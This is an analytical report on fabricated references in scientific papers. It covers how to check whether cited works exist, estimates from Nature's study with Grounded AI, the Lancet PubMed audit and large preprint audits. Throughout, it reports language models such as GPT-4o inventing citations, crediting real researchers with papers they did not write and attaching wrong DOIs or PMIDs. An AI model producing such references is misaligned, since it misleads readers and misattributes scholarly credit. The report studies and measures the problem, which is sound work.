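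Other fabricated references also credit real experts with papers they didn't write. One NeurIPS paper cites "Poisson equation for multiscale diffusions" by Étienne Pardoux and Alexander Veretennikov, who have often written together about the Poisson equation, but not under that title. Another cites the economist Claudia Goldin for "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap" in the *American Economic Review*. An economist might well accept the reference because Goldin won a Nobel prize for research on women's work and pay, but the volume and pages belong to an unrelated article. Denny and colleagues found a reference that credits a real paper on AI code generation to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, who are all prominent in computing education but did not write it.

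Titles cause a similar problem. People tend to remember a paper's topic better than the exact wording of its title, so a fluent paraphrase can feel familiar. *CiteAudit* also warns of titles in which a related technical term replaces the correct one. One NeurIPS reference gives the title "Freematch: A simple framework for long-tailed semi-supervised learning" and the year 2021. A paper with a very similar title appeared in 2023 at a different conference. A researcher who remembers the name FreeMatch might not notice that the rest is wrong.

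A database search looks for a record with the given title and authors, so it does not depend on any of this knowledge. If the record is missing, a well-known name does not change the result.

Ansari argues that fabricated references pass peer review because reviewers take shortcuts, checking whether the title sounds right, the link works and the names are familiar. This is plausible, but Ansari inferred it from the references without observing any reviewers. Two of the NeurIPS references listed "Firstname Lastname" as their author, which no specialist would find convincing. More likely, nobody read those entries closely, and the same may be true of many of the others.

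Specialists have an advantage when the database is wrong. Denny and colleagues found that the Association for Computing Machinery's records listed the surname Chesñevar as "Ches nevar". A program that compares names letter by letter could flag a correct reference to that author, but a colleague would recognise the name.

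## How to check by hand whether a cited work exists

Naddaf and Quill published the manual checking procedure as a three-step flowchart. The checker first tries the link or DOI in the reference. If that does not lead to the publication, the checker searches the web, and if that fails too, searches the archive of the journal named in the reference. As soon as the checker finds the publication, the reference passes and the checker moves on to the next one.

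The steps run from the quickest to the most conclusive. Trying a DOI takes a few seconds, but a failure is weak evidence that the work doesn't exist. Reading the journal's contents list takes longer but can show that the article isn't where the reference says it is. The web search is still necessary because a real article may have appeared in a different journal than the one cited.

The checker marks each reference "found", "not found" or "unable to check". A reference counts as "found" only if a record of the work itself, such as the publisher's page or a library's catalogue entry, matches it closely enough to describe the same work. It counts as "not found" only if the checker has got into the archive where the article should be and seen that it isn't there; an empty page of search results isn't enough. If the archive is closed, incomplete or in a language the checker can't read, the result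 is "unable to check".

The flowchart has no separate branch for a DOI that opens the wrong article, but it makes sense to treat this as a failure and go on to the web search. The last step doesn't suit whole books, since they have no journal archive. A reader can instead search the publisher's catalogue or WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of thousands of libraries.

### Results for the 100 publications

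The reporters confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of the 100 publications. In another 22, the suspicious references were to real works. The reporters could not determine whether the remaining 13 had an invalid reference, so the total is probably between 65 and 78. Each of the five publishers had more than five publications with references that the reporters could not validate, and none stood out.

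One invalid reference is enough to put a paper among the 65, but clearing a paper means tracing every suspicious reference in it. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of papers from computational linguistics conferences, the checkers had 2,950 papers to check and stopped on each one at the first hallucinated reference. This saves a lot of time, but it gives only the number of papers with hallucinated references, not the total number of those references.

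The reporters saw that some false alarms occurred because the software failed to recognise real works in certain journals' reference styles. Naddaf and Quill's own article shows how this could happen. Its ten references have no titles, and five have no DOI either. One reads "Linardon, J. et al. JMIR Ment. Health 12, e80371 (2025)". A person can open volume 12 of *JMIR Mental Health* and look for the article number, but a program that searches by title can't look up the reference.

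Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, a research technology company in London, gave Nature two more reasons why tools raise false alarms. Large databases may leave out references that they can't verify, so their records may not match the publishers' websites. If a reference has no DOI, software has trouble identifying the paper. These are general explanations, and Naddaf and Quill do not break the 22 papers down by cause. Badalova and Mayr found similar limits and inconsistent results in the five open tools they tested.

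Some of the 13 unresolved papers cited articles in regional journals in languages other than English. A small journal may have only its recent issues online, and its website may disappear if it closes. Other papers had mismatches that looked like human errors. If a reference has the right author and subject but the wrong year, and its title is close to that of a real article, the citing author may have meant that article, or a language model may have fabricated the reference. Sometimes only the citing author can say which, as with the "Mineclip" reference from NeurIPS.

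### The Schleider reference, step by step

The AI-generated reference to Schleider, Abel and Weisz is good practice because anyone can do every step of the check. It describes a 2022 article on single-session interventions in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351 to 378.

If the checker enters the DOI in the public resolver and gets an error, the article could still be real and the DOI mistyped.

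The checker then searches the web for the title and may find Schleider's real review for the same journal. The checker should compare every detail of the reference with that review, including the co-authors and the exact title, and then check what the journal published in 2022, rather than accept the reference with a note that the year is wrong.

Annual Reviews lists the whole contents of volume 18 on one page. None of the 20 articles is about single-session interventions, so Schleider's real review must be in another volume. The list can't be missing a 28-page article, because the 20 articles run from page 1 to page 552 and the only gaps are ten single pages. Those pages are all even-numbered and are presumably the blank backs of last pages.

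It helps to read the whole list, not just the entry at page 351. If the page numbers had been mistyped, the title would have appeared elsewhere in the volume. If the volume had been wrong, the title search should have found the article, because this journal puts everything online. With both explanations ruled out, the checker can record the reference as invalid.

Şahin and Karataş (2025), in *High-frequency hearing loss in chronic kidney disease*, cite a review by Jamaldeen, Tan, Healy and others to support a statement that toxins which build up in kidney disease may damage the inner ear. Morley lists this review among works that do not appear to exist. The reference has no DOI, so a checker cannot do the first step, but that does not count as failing it. In PubMed Central's copy of the paper, 28 of the 37 references have no DOI. Seven of those have a PMID, which can be used instead, but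 a checker would have to start the other 21 with a web search.

A reader can check the Jamaldeen reference by searching for its title and then looking at pages 11 to 21 of the *Journal of Nephrology*, volume 35, issue 1. This check cannot show who invented the work. Şahin and Karataş state that they used ChatGPT to improve grammar, style and clarity, so an AI error is plausible but not proven.

### Misleading results

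A working DOI proves only that somebody registered it, so the checker has to read the title on the page that opens. A dead DOI is equally weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. It may contain a typing error, and Morley points out that old DOIs can become obsolete when journals change hands and databases index their articles again. AI also adds wrong DOIs to real references. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health disorders, with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references (about 35) were fabricated. Of the rest, which described genuine publications, 45% (more than 60) contained errors, often incorrect or invalid DOIs. A checker who treated every faulty reference as fabricated would therefore have been wrong about most of them.

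Looking up the author can mislead too. The University of Arizona Global Campus (UAGC) advises students to look for the author's profile in Google Scholar and to be suspicious of common names such as "Smith, J." A profile is useful if it has a complete list of publications and the work isn't on it. But finding that the author exists shows very little, because so many fabricated references name real researchers. A common name also shows little, since many real papers have an author called Smith. UAGC's stronger test is to check whether the volume and issue match the journal. If they don't, the source may be fabricated.

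An author writing in English may translate the title of a Turkish or Portuguese article, so a search for the cited title may find nothing even though the article exists. PubMed also translates foreign titles, and its wording may differ from the author's. Names written in another script can have several spellings. The year, volume and first page don't change, so the checker can search for those along with the journal. Regional collections such as SciELO for Latin America, J-STAGE for Japan and CNKI for China are also worth searching before concluding that a work doesn't exist.

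A search can also return many results but none for the work itself. If every result is another paper's reference list, the checker has learned only that other people cited the same thing. Times Higher Education mentions an estimate, based on repeated misprints, that researchers copy many references from other papers without reading the works. Two people who mistype a page number will rarely make the same mistake, so a wrong number that appears in many papers has probably spread by copying. A fabricated reference can spread in the same way.

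*HalluCitation Matters* treated a search that returned only the citing paper as finding nothing. The same rule should apply if a search returns only citing papers, even ten of them, or only Google Scholar entries marked "citation", which may come from a fabricated reference. A result counts if it leads to an abstract, a full text, a contents list or a library's copy.

### When "not found" means "does not exist"

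A failed search is stronger evidence of fabrication when the same search would rarely miss a real work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all flagged references are fabricated. If the cited journal has a complete online archive, a careful check might miss one real article in 100, so a failed check makes it about 99% likely that the reference is fabricated. If the journal is a regional one with few issues online, the check might miss half of the real articles, and a failed check makes fabrication only 67% likely. Someone who called every untraceable reference in the second group fabricated would be wrong about a third of them, and the mistakes would mostly affect researchers who cite work in languages other than English.

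Denny and colleagues guard against this by requiring evidence that something in the reference is false. When a suspicious reference had no automatic match in the computing association's records, they looked up its title in Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers. If they found no credible record there, a second reviewer searched databases, publishers' pages, DOIs and the web. Even when all these searches failed, they called the reference hallucinated only if it contained details they could show to be fabricated, such as page numbers that belong to another article. They would not count a missing author or journal name as fabrication if the remaining details were correct and led to the work.

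*CiteAudit* allows only two verdicts, real and hallucinated. Its team searched databases, publishers' websites, Google Scholar and institutional repositories, and labelled a reference hallucinated if they found no matching record. This makes sense for a software test set, which needs a definite answer for every item, but the rule would also label a real pamphlet hallucinated if nobody could trace it. *HalluCitation Matters* has a third rule for cases where a similar paper exists. The reference counts as hallucinated if at least two key details, such as the authors and the page numbers, match no reliable source.

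Applied literally, the rules give different answers for some common cases:

| What the checker finds | Naddaf and Quill | *HalluCitation Matters* | *CiteAudit* | Denny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such article in the journal's complete archive or anywhere else | Invalid | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| A real article with false authors but otherwise correct details | Valid | Not counted | Hallucinated | Not counted |
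| A real article credited to the wrong journal, with false page numbers | Valid | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Not counted |
| Nothing, but the journal's archive is out of reach | Unresolved | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Not counted unless some detail is provably false |

Denny and colleagues seem to have been less strict than their written rule, because 17 of the 30 references they called hallucinated combined a real title with false authors.

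The last row matters most to a checker who may have to accuse someone. *HalluCitation Matters* describes its approach as conservative and generally gives papers the benefit of the doubt, so its checkers may have been more lenient in practice than its written rule requires. Nature's third outcome makes that leniency explicit, and little is lost, because someone with better access or the right language can still check the 13 unresolved papers.

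A checker can fairly write that a work does not exist if the reference gives a specific location, such as a volume and page range, a complete record of that location does not include the work, and a search for the title and authors does not find it elsewhere. If no complete record is available, or the reference is too vague to show where the work should be, the checker can only call the work "unverified". The citing author can then settle the question by sending a copy.

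## How far the 65 papers support an estimate for all of science

The reporters confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of about 4,000 publications, or 1.6%. At that rate, about 114,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly works published in 2025 would contain at least one invalid reference. The sample was slightly larger than 4,000, which lowers the rate a little, so "more than 110,000" fairly states the result.

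Nature's main claim, "at least tens of thousands", is more cautious. The larger number is right only if the rest of science has the same rate as the sample, which the study could not show. If the main claim means 20,000 or more, it requires a rate of only 0.29% across the 7 million works, less than a fifth of the rate in the sample. It could hold even if only the five publishers had affected publications. For example, if they produced 2 million of the 7 million works (an invented figure), a rate of 1.6% in their output would give about 32,000 affected publications.

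Some accounts claim more than Nature did. The Slop News article *97 million citations scanned fake references surged 12 fold* presents the 1.6% as Nature's estimate for 2025 publications in general, which amounts to accepting the figure of 110,000. Two days after Nature's article appeared, Morley gave an even higher figure, writing that Grounded AI was estimating "hundreds of thousands of papers" for 2025. That means at least 200,000, or 2.9% of 7 million, well above the rate that the reporters confirmed. His post gives no calculation, and it refers to papers with "hallucinated citation issues", which may include real works listed under the wrong authors, so his total and Nature's may cover different problems. Writing "at least 10,000", on the other hand, understates Nature's minimum, since "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

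### The margin of error

Another random sample of 4,000 publications would probably not contain exactly 65 bad ones. The count of a rare event varies between samples by roughly its square root, here about 8. About 95% of samples fall within twice that distance, so a repeat of the study would usually find between 49 and 81. Wilson's method, a standard formula that works better than this shortcut when a rate is close to zero, gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 2.1%, or about 90,000 to 145,000 of 7 million publications.

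This interval accounts only for random sampling error. It applies to all of science only if the 4,000 publications are representative and the reporters found every paper with fabricated references among them. A sample ten times as large would shrink the interval to about a third of its width, but any bias from leaving out certain publishers would remain just as large.

### Which way the estimate is off

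The total is very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. Each row below varies one assumption and keeps the rest of the calculation the same. The figures in the last two rows are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Affected publications |
|---|---|
| 65 bad papers in 4,000, and 7 million publications | 114,000 |
| The 13 publications that the reporters could not resolve were also bad | 137,000 |
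| Science produced 5.7 million publications instead of 7 million | 93,000 |
| Elsevier had half of the five publishers' output and a rate of only 1% | 97,000 |
| 300 more publications carried some risk, and one in five was bad | 219,000 |

**The analysis covered only five publishers.** The Slop News' *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don't exist* argues that the true figure is "almost certainly higher", because large publishers have more resources for screening than small ones. This is plausible for journals that charge authors and barely edit what they print. But a learned society with one careful editor may do better than any of the five, and a publisher that could afford to check references may not have done so in 2025.

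There is a little evidence from outside the five publishers. Denny and colleagues found hallucinated references in 2.3% of papers at the 2026 SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a computing education conference whose proceedings the Association for Computing Machinery publishes. That is above 1.6%, but it comes from a single conference in a field where people use AI heavily.

The estimate also depends on the mix of subjects and article types. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 2.5 million papers for non-existent references and found markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields. In the Lancet audit, review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The other publishers' rate is probably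 higher than that of the five if they publish more social science or more reviews, and probably lower if they publish less of either, so the direction of this bias is uncertain.

The analysis sampled each publisher equally, so Sage, which publishes a lot of social science, counted as much as the far larger Elsevier. This may have given too much weight to a subject with a high rate, which would make 1.6% too high. The effect is probably modest. In the table's example, Elsevier's rate is a little over half the average of the other four publishers, and the total falls by only 15%.

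The total number of publications depends on which types an index counts. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The latest crisis* (2024), which studied chatbot phrases that authors had left in their papers, used a total of nearly 5.7 million research and review articles from the database Dimensions. That total excludes other types of publication and predates 2025, so it can't replace the 7 million, but it shows how much the choice of types can matter. A repeat of the calculation would need a total that covers the same types as Nature's sample, including book chapters and conference papers.

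**The reporters checked only 100 publications.** A few hundred more carried some risk according to Grounded AI's score, and the 1.6% counts all of them as having no fabricated references, which biases it downward. If there were 300 of these and one in five had a fabricated reference, that would add 60 papers to the 65, and the rate would nearly double, to 3.1%. Morley's "hundreds of thousands" would then be correct even under Nature's narrower definition.

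The proportion of the 300 papers that contain fabricated references is unknown. Counting all 300 would be wrong, since many flagged references turn out to be harmless mismatches. But the proportion was 65% in the top 100, so at least some of the remaining papers probably contain fabricated references too.

A random check of 60 of the 300 papers would have helped a lot. If it had turned up 12 bad ones, the reporters could have estimated that the 300 contained between about 35 and 95. Adding those to the 65 would put the rate in the whole sample between 2.5% and 4%, with 60% more checking. Similar studies would benefit from spending part of their checking time on papers below the cutoff, including some that the software rated safe.

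For the five publishers, 1.6% is more likely to be too low than too high, because the missed papers probably lower the estimate more than equal weighting raises it. For other publishers, the figure is a reasonable guess.

### From "does not exist" to "made by AI"

The reporters' searches could show that a cited work does not seem to exist, but not whether a person or an AI invented it. The analysis relied on Grounded AI for that. Grounded AI argued that the errors differ in kind from those people made before language models, because older faulty references mostly still led to a real work, while the newer ones often describe a work that nobody wrote.

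The company's evidence came from its 20,000 generated papers. These can show that a language model often makes a certain error. To show that people rarely make it, the study would also have needed a set of papers from before ChatGPT, screened and checked in the same way, which it did not have.

The comparison would have been simple but laborious. Grounded AI could have run the same software on 4,000 publications from 2019, and the reporters could have checked the 100 with the highest scores. If three of those had invalid references, almost all of the 65 would reflect a new problem, but if 30 did, nearly half of the problem would predate the AI tools blamed for it.

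Thirty would be surprising, but the figure would not be zero. Tay, a librarian, argues in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that "ghost references", which point to no real publication, existed before language models. He describes one that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar. It named Williamson and Piattoeva, who had written together on related subjects in 2019 and 2020 but had not written the cited work. Tay suspects that most people who saw it first assumed a language model had made it up. The reference has real authors, the right subject and a missing work, all features that Grounded AI associates with AI. If people also produced such references by misremembering or miscopying real ones, these features are weaker evidence of AI use than they seem.

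Even so, the older kind of faulty reference would have to be very common to undermine Nature's main claim. If a fifth of the 65 papers had nothing to do with AI, 52 would remain, and the same extrapolation would still give 91,000 publications.

Better evidence that AI is the main cause comes from outside the study. Zhao and colleagues, who did compare papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT, also tested whether subfields that use AI more have higher rates of non-existent references. They estimated AI use from the language of arXiv abstracts and found a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Individual papers showed the same tendency. A correlation of this size leaves most of the variation between subfields unexplained, and a fast-growing field might have both more AI use and more careless authors. Still, the correlation is what one would expect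 if AI were the main cause, and any other explanation would have to account for it.

The timing fits less well, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and researchers soon began to use it for writing, but the steepest rise in non-existent references started in mid-2024. Slow peer review could explain the delay in journals but not in preprints, which usually appear within days and make up three of the four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied. They suggest that the later rise came from newer tools that search the web and add references automatically. These tools generally invent a smaller share of their references than the early chatbots did, so this explanation works only if authors let them supply many more references.

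Jung and colleagues point out that the Lancet audit did not establish a cause either, because paper mills, deliberate misconduct and uncritical use of AI could all have contributed. The same is true of Nature's 65 papers, and these causes can overlap. A paper mill may well use a language model, and an author who deliberately pads a reference list can now ask a chatbot to do it. Calling such a reference "AI-generated" is accurate but doesn't explain why it was included.

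An author may also have copied a fabricated reference from someone else's paper without using AI. The date given for the missing work can sometimes help show when the reference was fabricated. Nobody can have copied a reference to a 2024 article unchanged from a paper published in 2019, so a person or software must have produced it recently. A reference to a missing 2015 article could have been produced recently or copied from an older paper.

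An estimate for thousands of papers can't settle an individual case. Zhao and colleagues use "hallucinated citations" for the excess over the earlier rate and do not classify single references. An editor querying one of the 65 papers has good grounds to say that a cited work can't be found, but would need more evidence, such as the author's own account, to say that AI invented it.

### Who had an interest in the result

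Grounded AI sells Veracity, the tool that did the screening, so it benefits commercially from a high count. Morley, the company's head of product, warns publishers in *The fake citation landscape* that journals will face punishment for fake or inaccurate references, calls the problem "entirely solvable" with the right checks, and mentions that Veracity found all the examples in the article. This is a reason to give less weight to the claims that depend on the company's word alone. It doesn't make the examples wrong, and anyone can look them up.

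The count of 65 does not depend on the company's word, because the reporters checked those papers themselves. They also reported the software's false alarms, even though these reflect poorly on it. The attribution to AI is less well supported, since the company has not published the error rates from its generated papers. The estimate of "hundreds of thousands" is the least supported, because it comes from the company without a published calculation.

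Nature's publisher, Springer Nature, is one of the five publishers in the study, which gave Nature a reason to prefer that a competitor have the worst record. The news team is editorially independent of the publisher, and there is no sign that anyone interfered. The sample was too small to rank the publishers, so it is unsurprising that none of the five stood out. Nature could remove most of the remaining doubt by publishing the number of papers sampled and confirmed for each publisher.

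## How the result compares with other counts

Other researchers have counted fabricated references in published papers, and their results for 2025 range from about 1 paper in 458 to about 1 in 20. The teams searched different literature and used different definitions, which accounts for much of the spread.

They also counted in different units. Nature's 1.6% is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, but other teams report the share of references that are fabricated. The share of papers is normally much higher, because each paper has dozens of references. A simple formula converts one into the other:

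share of papers affected = share of references fabricated × references per paper ÷ fabricated references per affected paper

For example, suppose that 0.1% of references are fabricated, papers have 50 references each, and an affected paper has 1.5 fabricated references on average. Then 3.3% of papers are affected.

### The Lancet audit of biomedical papers

In May 2026, The Lancet published a research letter reporting an audit by Maxim Topaz's team at Columbia University. The audit covers the open-access part of PubMed Central from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. It includes 2,471,758 papers and 125,615,773 references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

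The team checked only the roughly 97.1 million references with a PMID and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Badalova and Mayr write that references with a DOI also qualified, but HealthDay and Practical Neurology mention only PMIDs.

Software compared each reference with the record for its PMID, and filters removed harmless mismatches, such as shortened titles. The team then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. As CIDRAP explains, the team counted a title found in any of these as a reference error, meaning a real work with the wrong identifier, and counted the rest as fabricated. The audit could therefore catch only fabricated references that carried another paper's PMID.

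The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, of which 2,564 (91%) had one or two each. Some reports misstate these figures. Retraction Watch swaps two digits and gives 4,406 references, and CIDRAP writes that 91% of 2,564 affected papers had one or two, mistaking 2,564 for the total number of affected papers.

The letter reports the increase in two ways:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
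|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (21.8 per 10,000) | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (36.1 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

The widely reported "12-fold" increase is the rise in fabricated references per 10,000 papers from 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. The share of papers affected rose more slowly, about sixfold from 2023 to 2025 and tenfold by early 2026, because affected papers came to have more fabricated references each. They averaged about 1.6 in early 2026, compared with 1.1 in 2023. Tay reports the two measures separately.

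The audit found a 57% higher fabrication rate in review articles, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6 for other papers. These figures almost certainly count papers with at least one fabricated reference, although Topaz described them in an interview with 林 as numbers of fabricated references. Across the whole audit, there were 11.4 affected papers per 10,000, which fits if about one paper in eight is a review. There were 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which would fit only if reviews made up about 95% of the literature. As Topaz pointed out, reviews also have longer reference lists, which could account for some of the difference.

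### Precision, recall and criticism

The team estimated that 91% of the 4,046 references its system flagged were fabricated, or about 3,680. Retraction Watch reports that the team validated the system on 500 records. If all 500 were flagged references, the true figure would likely be between about 88% and 93%. The University of Eastern Finland's press release on the audit gives the number of affected papers as nearly 3,000, which is slightly too high because some references were wrongly flagged. About 2,560 is more likely, since most of the papers had only one flagged reference.

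Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem, because even a tiny error rate produces a huge number of them at this scale. Wrongly flagging one reference in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of references the system reported. A precision of 91% implies about 360 false alarms, or one in 270,000 references.

The team did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references it missed. Checking a random sample by hand would hardly help, because the audit found only one fabricated reference per 24,000 checked. At that rate, even a sample of 100,000 references would contain about four. It would be more practical to add known fabrications to the data and count how many the system flags.

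Ella Flemyng heads editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. She told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the letter lacked considerable detail about the methods. The missing detail matters most for the filters, where a language model helped decide which mismatches were harmless. If the filters excluded too many mismatches, they removed fabricated references before anyone searched for the titles, and readers could not tell this from the 91%.

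Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University called the analysis "simplistic" because it did not distinguish references critical to a paper's findings from less important ones. An invented trial in a meta-analysis is far more harmful than an invented source for a background remark. The total is therefore a poor measure of harm, though this doesn't make the count wrong. Nature's count has the same limitation.

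The rate of fabricated references varied between publishers. According to the team's website, one publisher's rate was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals. Topaz declined to identify individual publishers' rates, saying that a comparison would mislead without adjusting for the number and type of papers. Topaz did say that the problem was concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers. CIDRAP also describes a pattern typical of paper mills. The same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria.

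### An estimate from 111 million references

In a May 2026 preprint, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references they could not match to a real work, and how much that share had grown since language models came into wide use. They did not try to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated.

The researchers first searched for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out entries that were probably not academic works, and excluding these cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Correcting badly extracted titles and searching again reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clearly matching record or several papers that cited the same title. Counting citations as evidence makes it less likely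 that obscure real works are rejected, but it also means that a nonexistent work is accepted if several papers have cited it.

The references still unmatched after these steps include many ordinary errors, so the researchers subtracted a baseline. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it was 1% then and 1.4% in August 2025. The estimated rate of hallucinated references in August 2025 would be the difference, 0.4%. The real estimates for that month were:

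| Collection | Papers in the audit | References | Estimated share hallucinated | Estimated number in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities preprints) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample of recent papers) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

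Zhao and colleagues evidently scaled up the PubMed Central number from the sample to the whole collection. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the monthly total, although SSRN has a far higher rate. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. That figure counts references, so it isn't comparable with Nature's "tens of thousands" of publications.

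The subtraction works only if ordinary matching failures stayed about as common as before, and they may not have. Papers from 2025 cite many works from the same year, which indexes may not have added yet, but indexes have had years to add the works that 2021 papers cite. That would make the estimate too high. If indexes have improved their coverage, the estimate would be too low. The search also checks only titles, so it misses references that pair a real title with invented authors, and it works poorly in fields that leave titles out of references. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound. Denny and colleagues are more cautious, saying that such audits give broad estimates that can't be attributed to hallucination without careful manual checks.

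Fabricated references usually made up a small share of a paper's reference list. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points over the study period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.018 points. When the researchers sorted journals into ten groups by scientific impact, the top group had a markedly lower rate and the bottom group a markedly higher one. Rates in the other eight groups varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend.

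### Who adds these references, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues could not tell which unmatched references were hallucinated, so they used probabilities to study the authors. With the invented rates above, 0.4 of every 1.4 unmatched references would be hallucinated. Each unmatched reference from that month would then have a probability p of 0.29 of being hallucinated and a probability q of 0.71 of being an ordinary failure. For matched references, both are zero. The researchers then fitted this equation:

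y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is the characteristic under study, such as the number of papers an author had published before. The terms γ and δ allow for differences between fields and between months, α is a constant, and ε is the remaining variation. The researchers were interested in β, the difference associated with hallucinated references. Ordinary matching failures have their own term, θ, so they should not distort β.

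Papers with hallucinated references had last authors who had published much less by 2022 than those on comparable papers. The gap was 62.1% on arXiv, 62.6% on bioRxiv, 73.2% on SSRN and 27.4% in PubMed Central. Papers by single authors and small teams also had higher rates of hallucinated references. Newer researchers may use AI more, and they know the literature less well, so they are less likely to notice an invented paper. Small teams have fewer people to check the reference list.

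By 2025, the output of these less experienced authors had grown, relative to the comparison group, to 3.13 times its earlier level on SSRN and 1.33 times in PubMed Central, with arXiv and bioRxiv in between. They were then publishing about as much as the comparison group. This fits the idea that AI helps them write more papers, but the study can't rule out that some were at an early stage of their careers, when output grows quickly.

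The researchers used the arXiv data to study who gets credit in hallucinated references. Names in these references were 22.2% less likely to match any real author's profile. The names that did match tended to belong to prominent people, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the authors in comparable real references. These people were also more often male, by 6.4 percentage points, though the researchers call the evidence for a gender bias only suggestive.

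The real references in the same papers also favoured productive, highly cited authors. If AI chose many of these references, it may be shifting credit toward well-known researchers in a way that checks for fabricated references would not detect. But inexperienced authors may also choose famous papers without AI, so this evidence is weaker than that from the fabricated references.

### Why Nature's rate is seven times the Lancet rate

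Nature's rate of 1.6% is about seven times the Lancet audit's 2025 rate of 0.22%, or 1 in 458. Both studies looked for works that don't exist, so the definition explains little of the gap. Precision also explains little, because even a perfect system would have removed only about a tenth of the Lancet cases.

The most likely cause is the exclusion of references without a PMID. PubMed doesn't assign PMIDs to works that don't exist, so a fabricated reference has one only if someone or something attached the wrong number. In a later study that looks back on the audit, Topaz and colleagues describe references with invented titles and authors but identifiers that lead to unrelated papers. A language model can produce such a reference because PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so an invented number often belongs to a real paper.

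A reader's comment below the Retraction Watch article suggests another explanation. Few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so software at the publisher or PubMed Central probably adds most of them, and it sometimes matches a fabricated reference to a real paper. If the software correctly finds no match, the reference gets no PMID and the audit does not check it. If the comment is right, the audit mainly caught fabrications that software had wrongly matched to real papers.

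The 28.5 million excluded references could easily account for the whole gap. To raise the total sevenfold, about 24,000 of them would need to be fabricated, or one in every 1,200. That is 20 times the rate among the references with a PMID, but we would expect a work that doesn't exist to have no PMID.

The 111-million-reference audit supports this explanation because it also covers PubMed Central but doesn't require a PMID. Its estimate for August 2025 alone, 8,140 hallucinated references, is twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. At about 51 references per paper, a rate of 0.27% means nearly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers, which is 27 times the Lancet figure for late 2025.

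A gap that large suggests that Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real works. If each affected paper had 1.44 fabricated references, as in the Lancet audit, their rate would mean that 9.6% of PubMed Central papers were affected. Their counts of papers suggest a lower figure, because the share of papers with a few unmatched references rose by only 1.43 percentage points. That rise excludes new fabrications in papers that already had an ordinary unmatched reference, so the true share may well be between the two figures. Even 1.43% is more than six times the Lancet rate.

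The choice of subjects probably explains part of the difference between Nature and The Lancet. Nature's sample included the social sciences and computer science, which have higher rates of fabricated references than medicine. On SSRN, the share of hallucinated references was seven times that in PubMed Central. But if a quarter of Nature's sample had seven times the biomedical rate and the rest matched it, the overall rate would be only 2.5 times the biomedical rate.

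Two other differences should have made Nature's rate lower than that of an audit covering only open-access papers. Nature's reporters checked only the 100 most suspicious papers, so a complete check would have widened the gap. Nature's sample was also not limited to open-access papers, which should have lowered its rate if fabricated references are concentrated in large open-access journals, as Topaz said.

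### Counts at computer science conferences

Conference papers are easier to audit thoroughly because there are fewer of them and they mostly cite well-indexed work. The largest hand-checked count in computational linguistics, *HalluCitation Matters* by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, covers 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences and their workshops. The share of papers with a hallucinated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 (20 papers) to 2.59% in 2025 (275 papers), and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings.

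These figures are probably too low. The researchers extracted 741,656 references but followed up only those that mentioned arXiv or one of the computational linguistics venues, so they would have missed a reference to an invented article in a psychology journal. Their software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and the hand check confirmed fabricated references in 295 of those papers.

Their results also show that a cutoff like Nature's can miss many cases. Among papers with at least three flagged references, 57% had a hallucinated reference, compared with 5% of papers with a single flag. But there were so many papers with only one or two flags that they accounted for 199 of the 295 confirmed cases. Checking only papers with three or more flags would have found about a third of the cases. If Nature's cutoff missed the same proportion, its true rate would be nearly 5%. However, it may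 have missed fewer, because Grounded AI's score uses more information than the number of flags.

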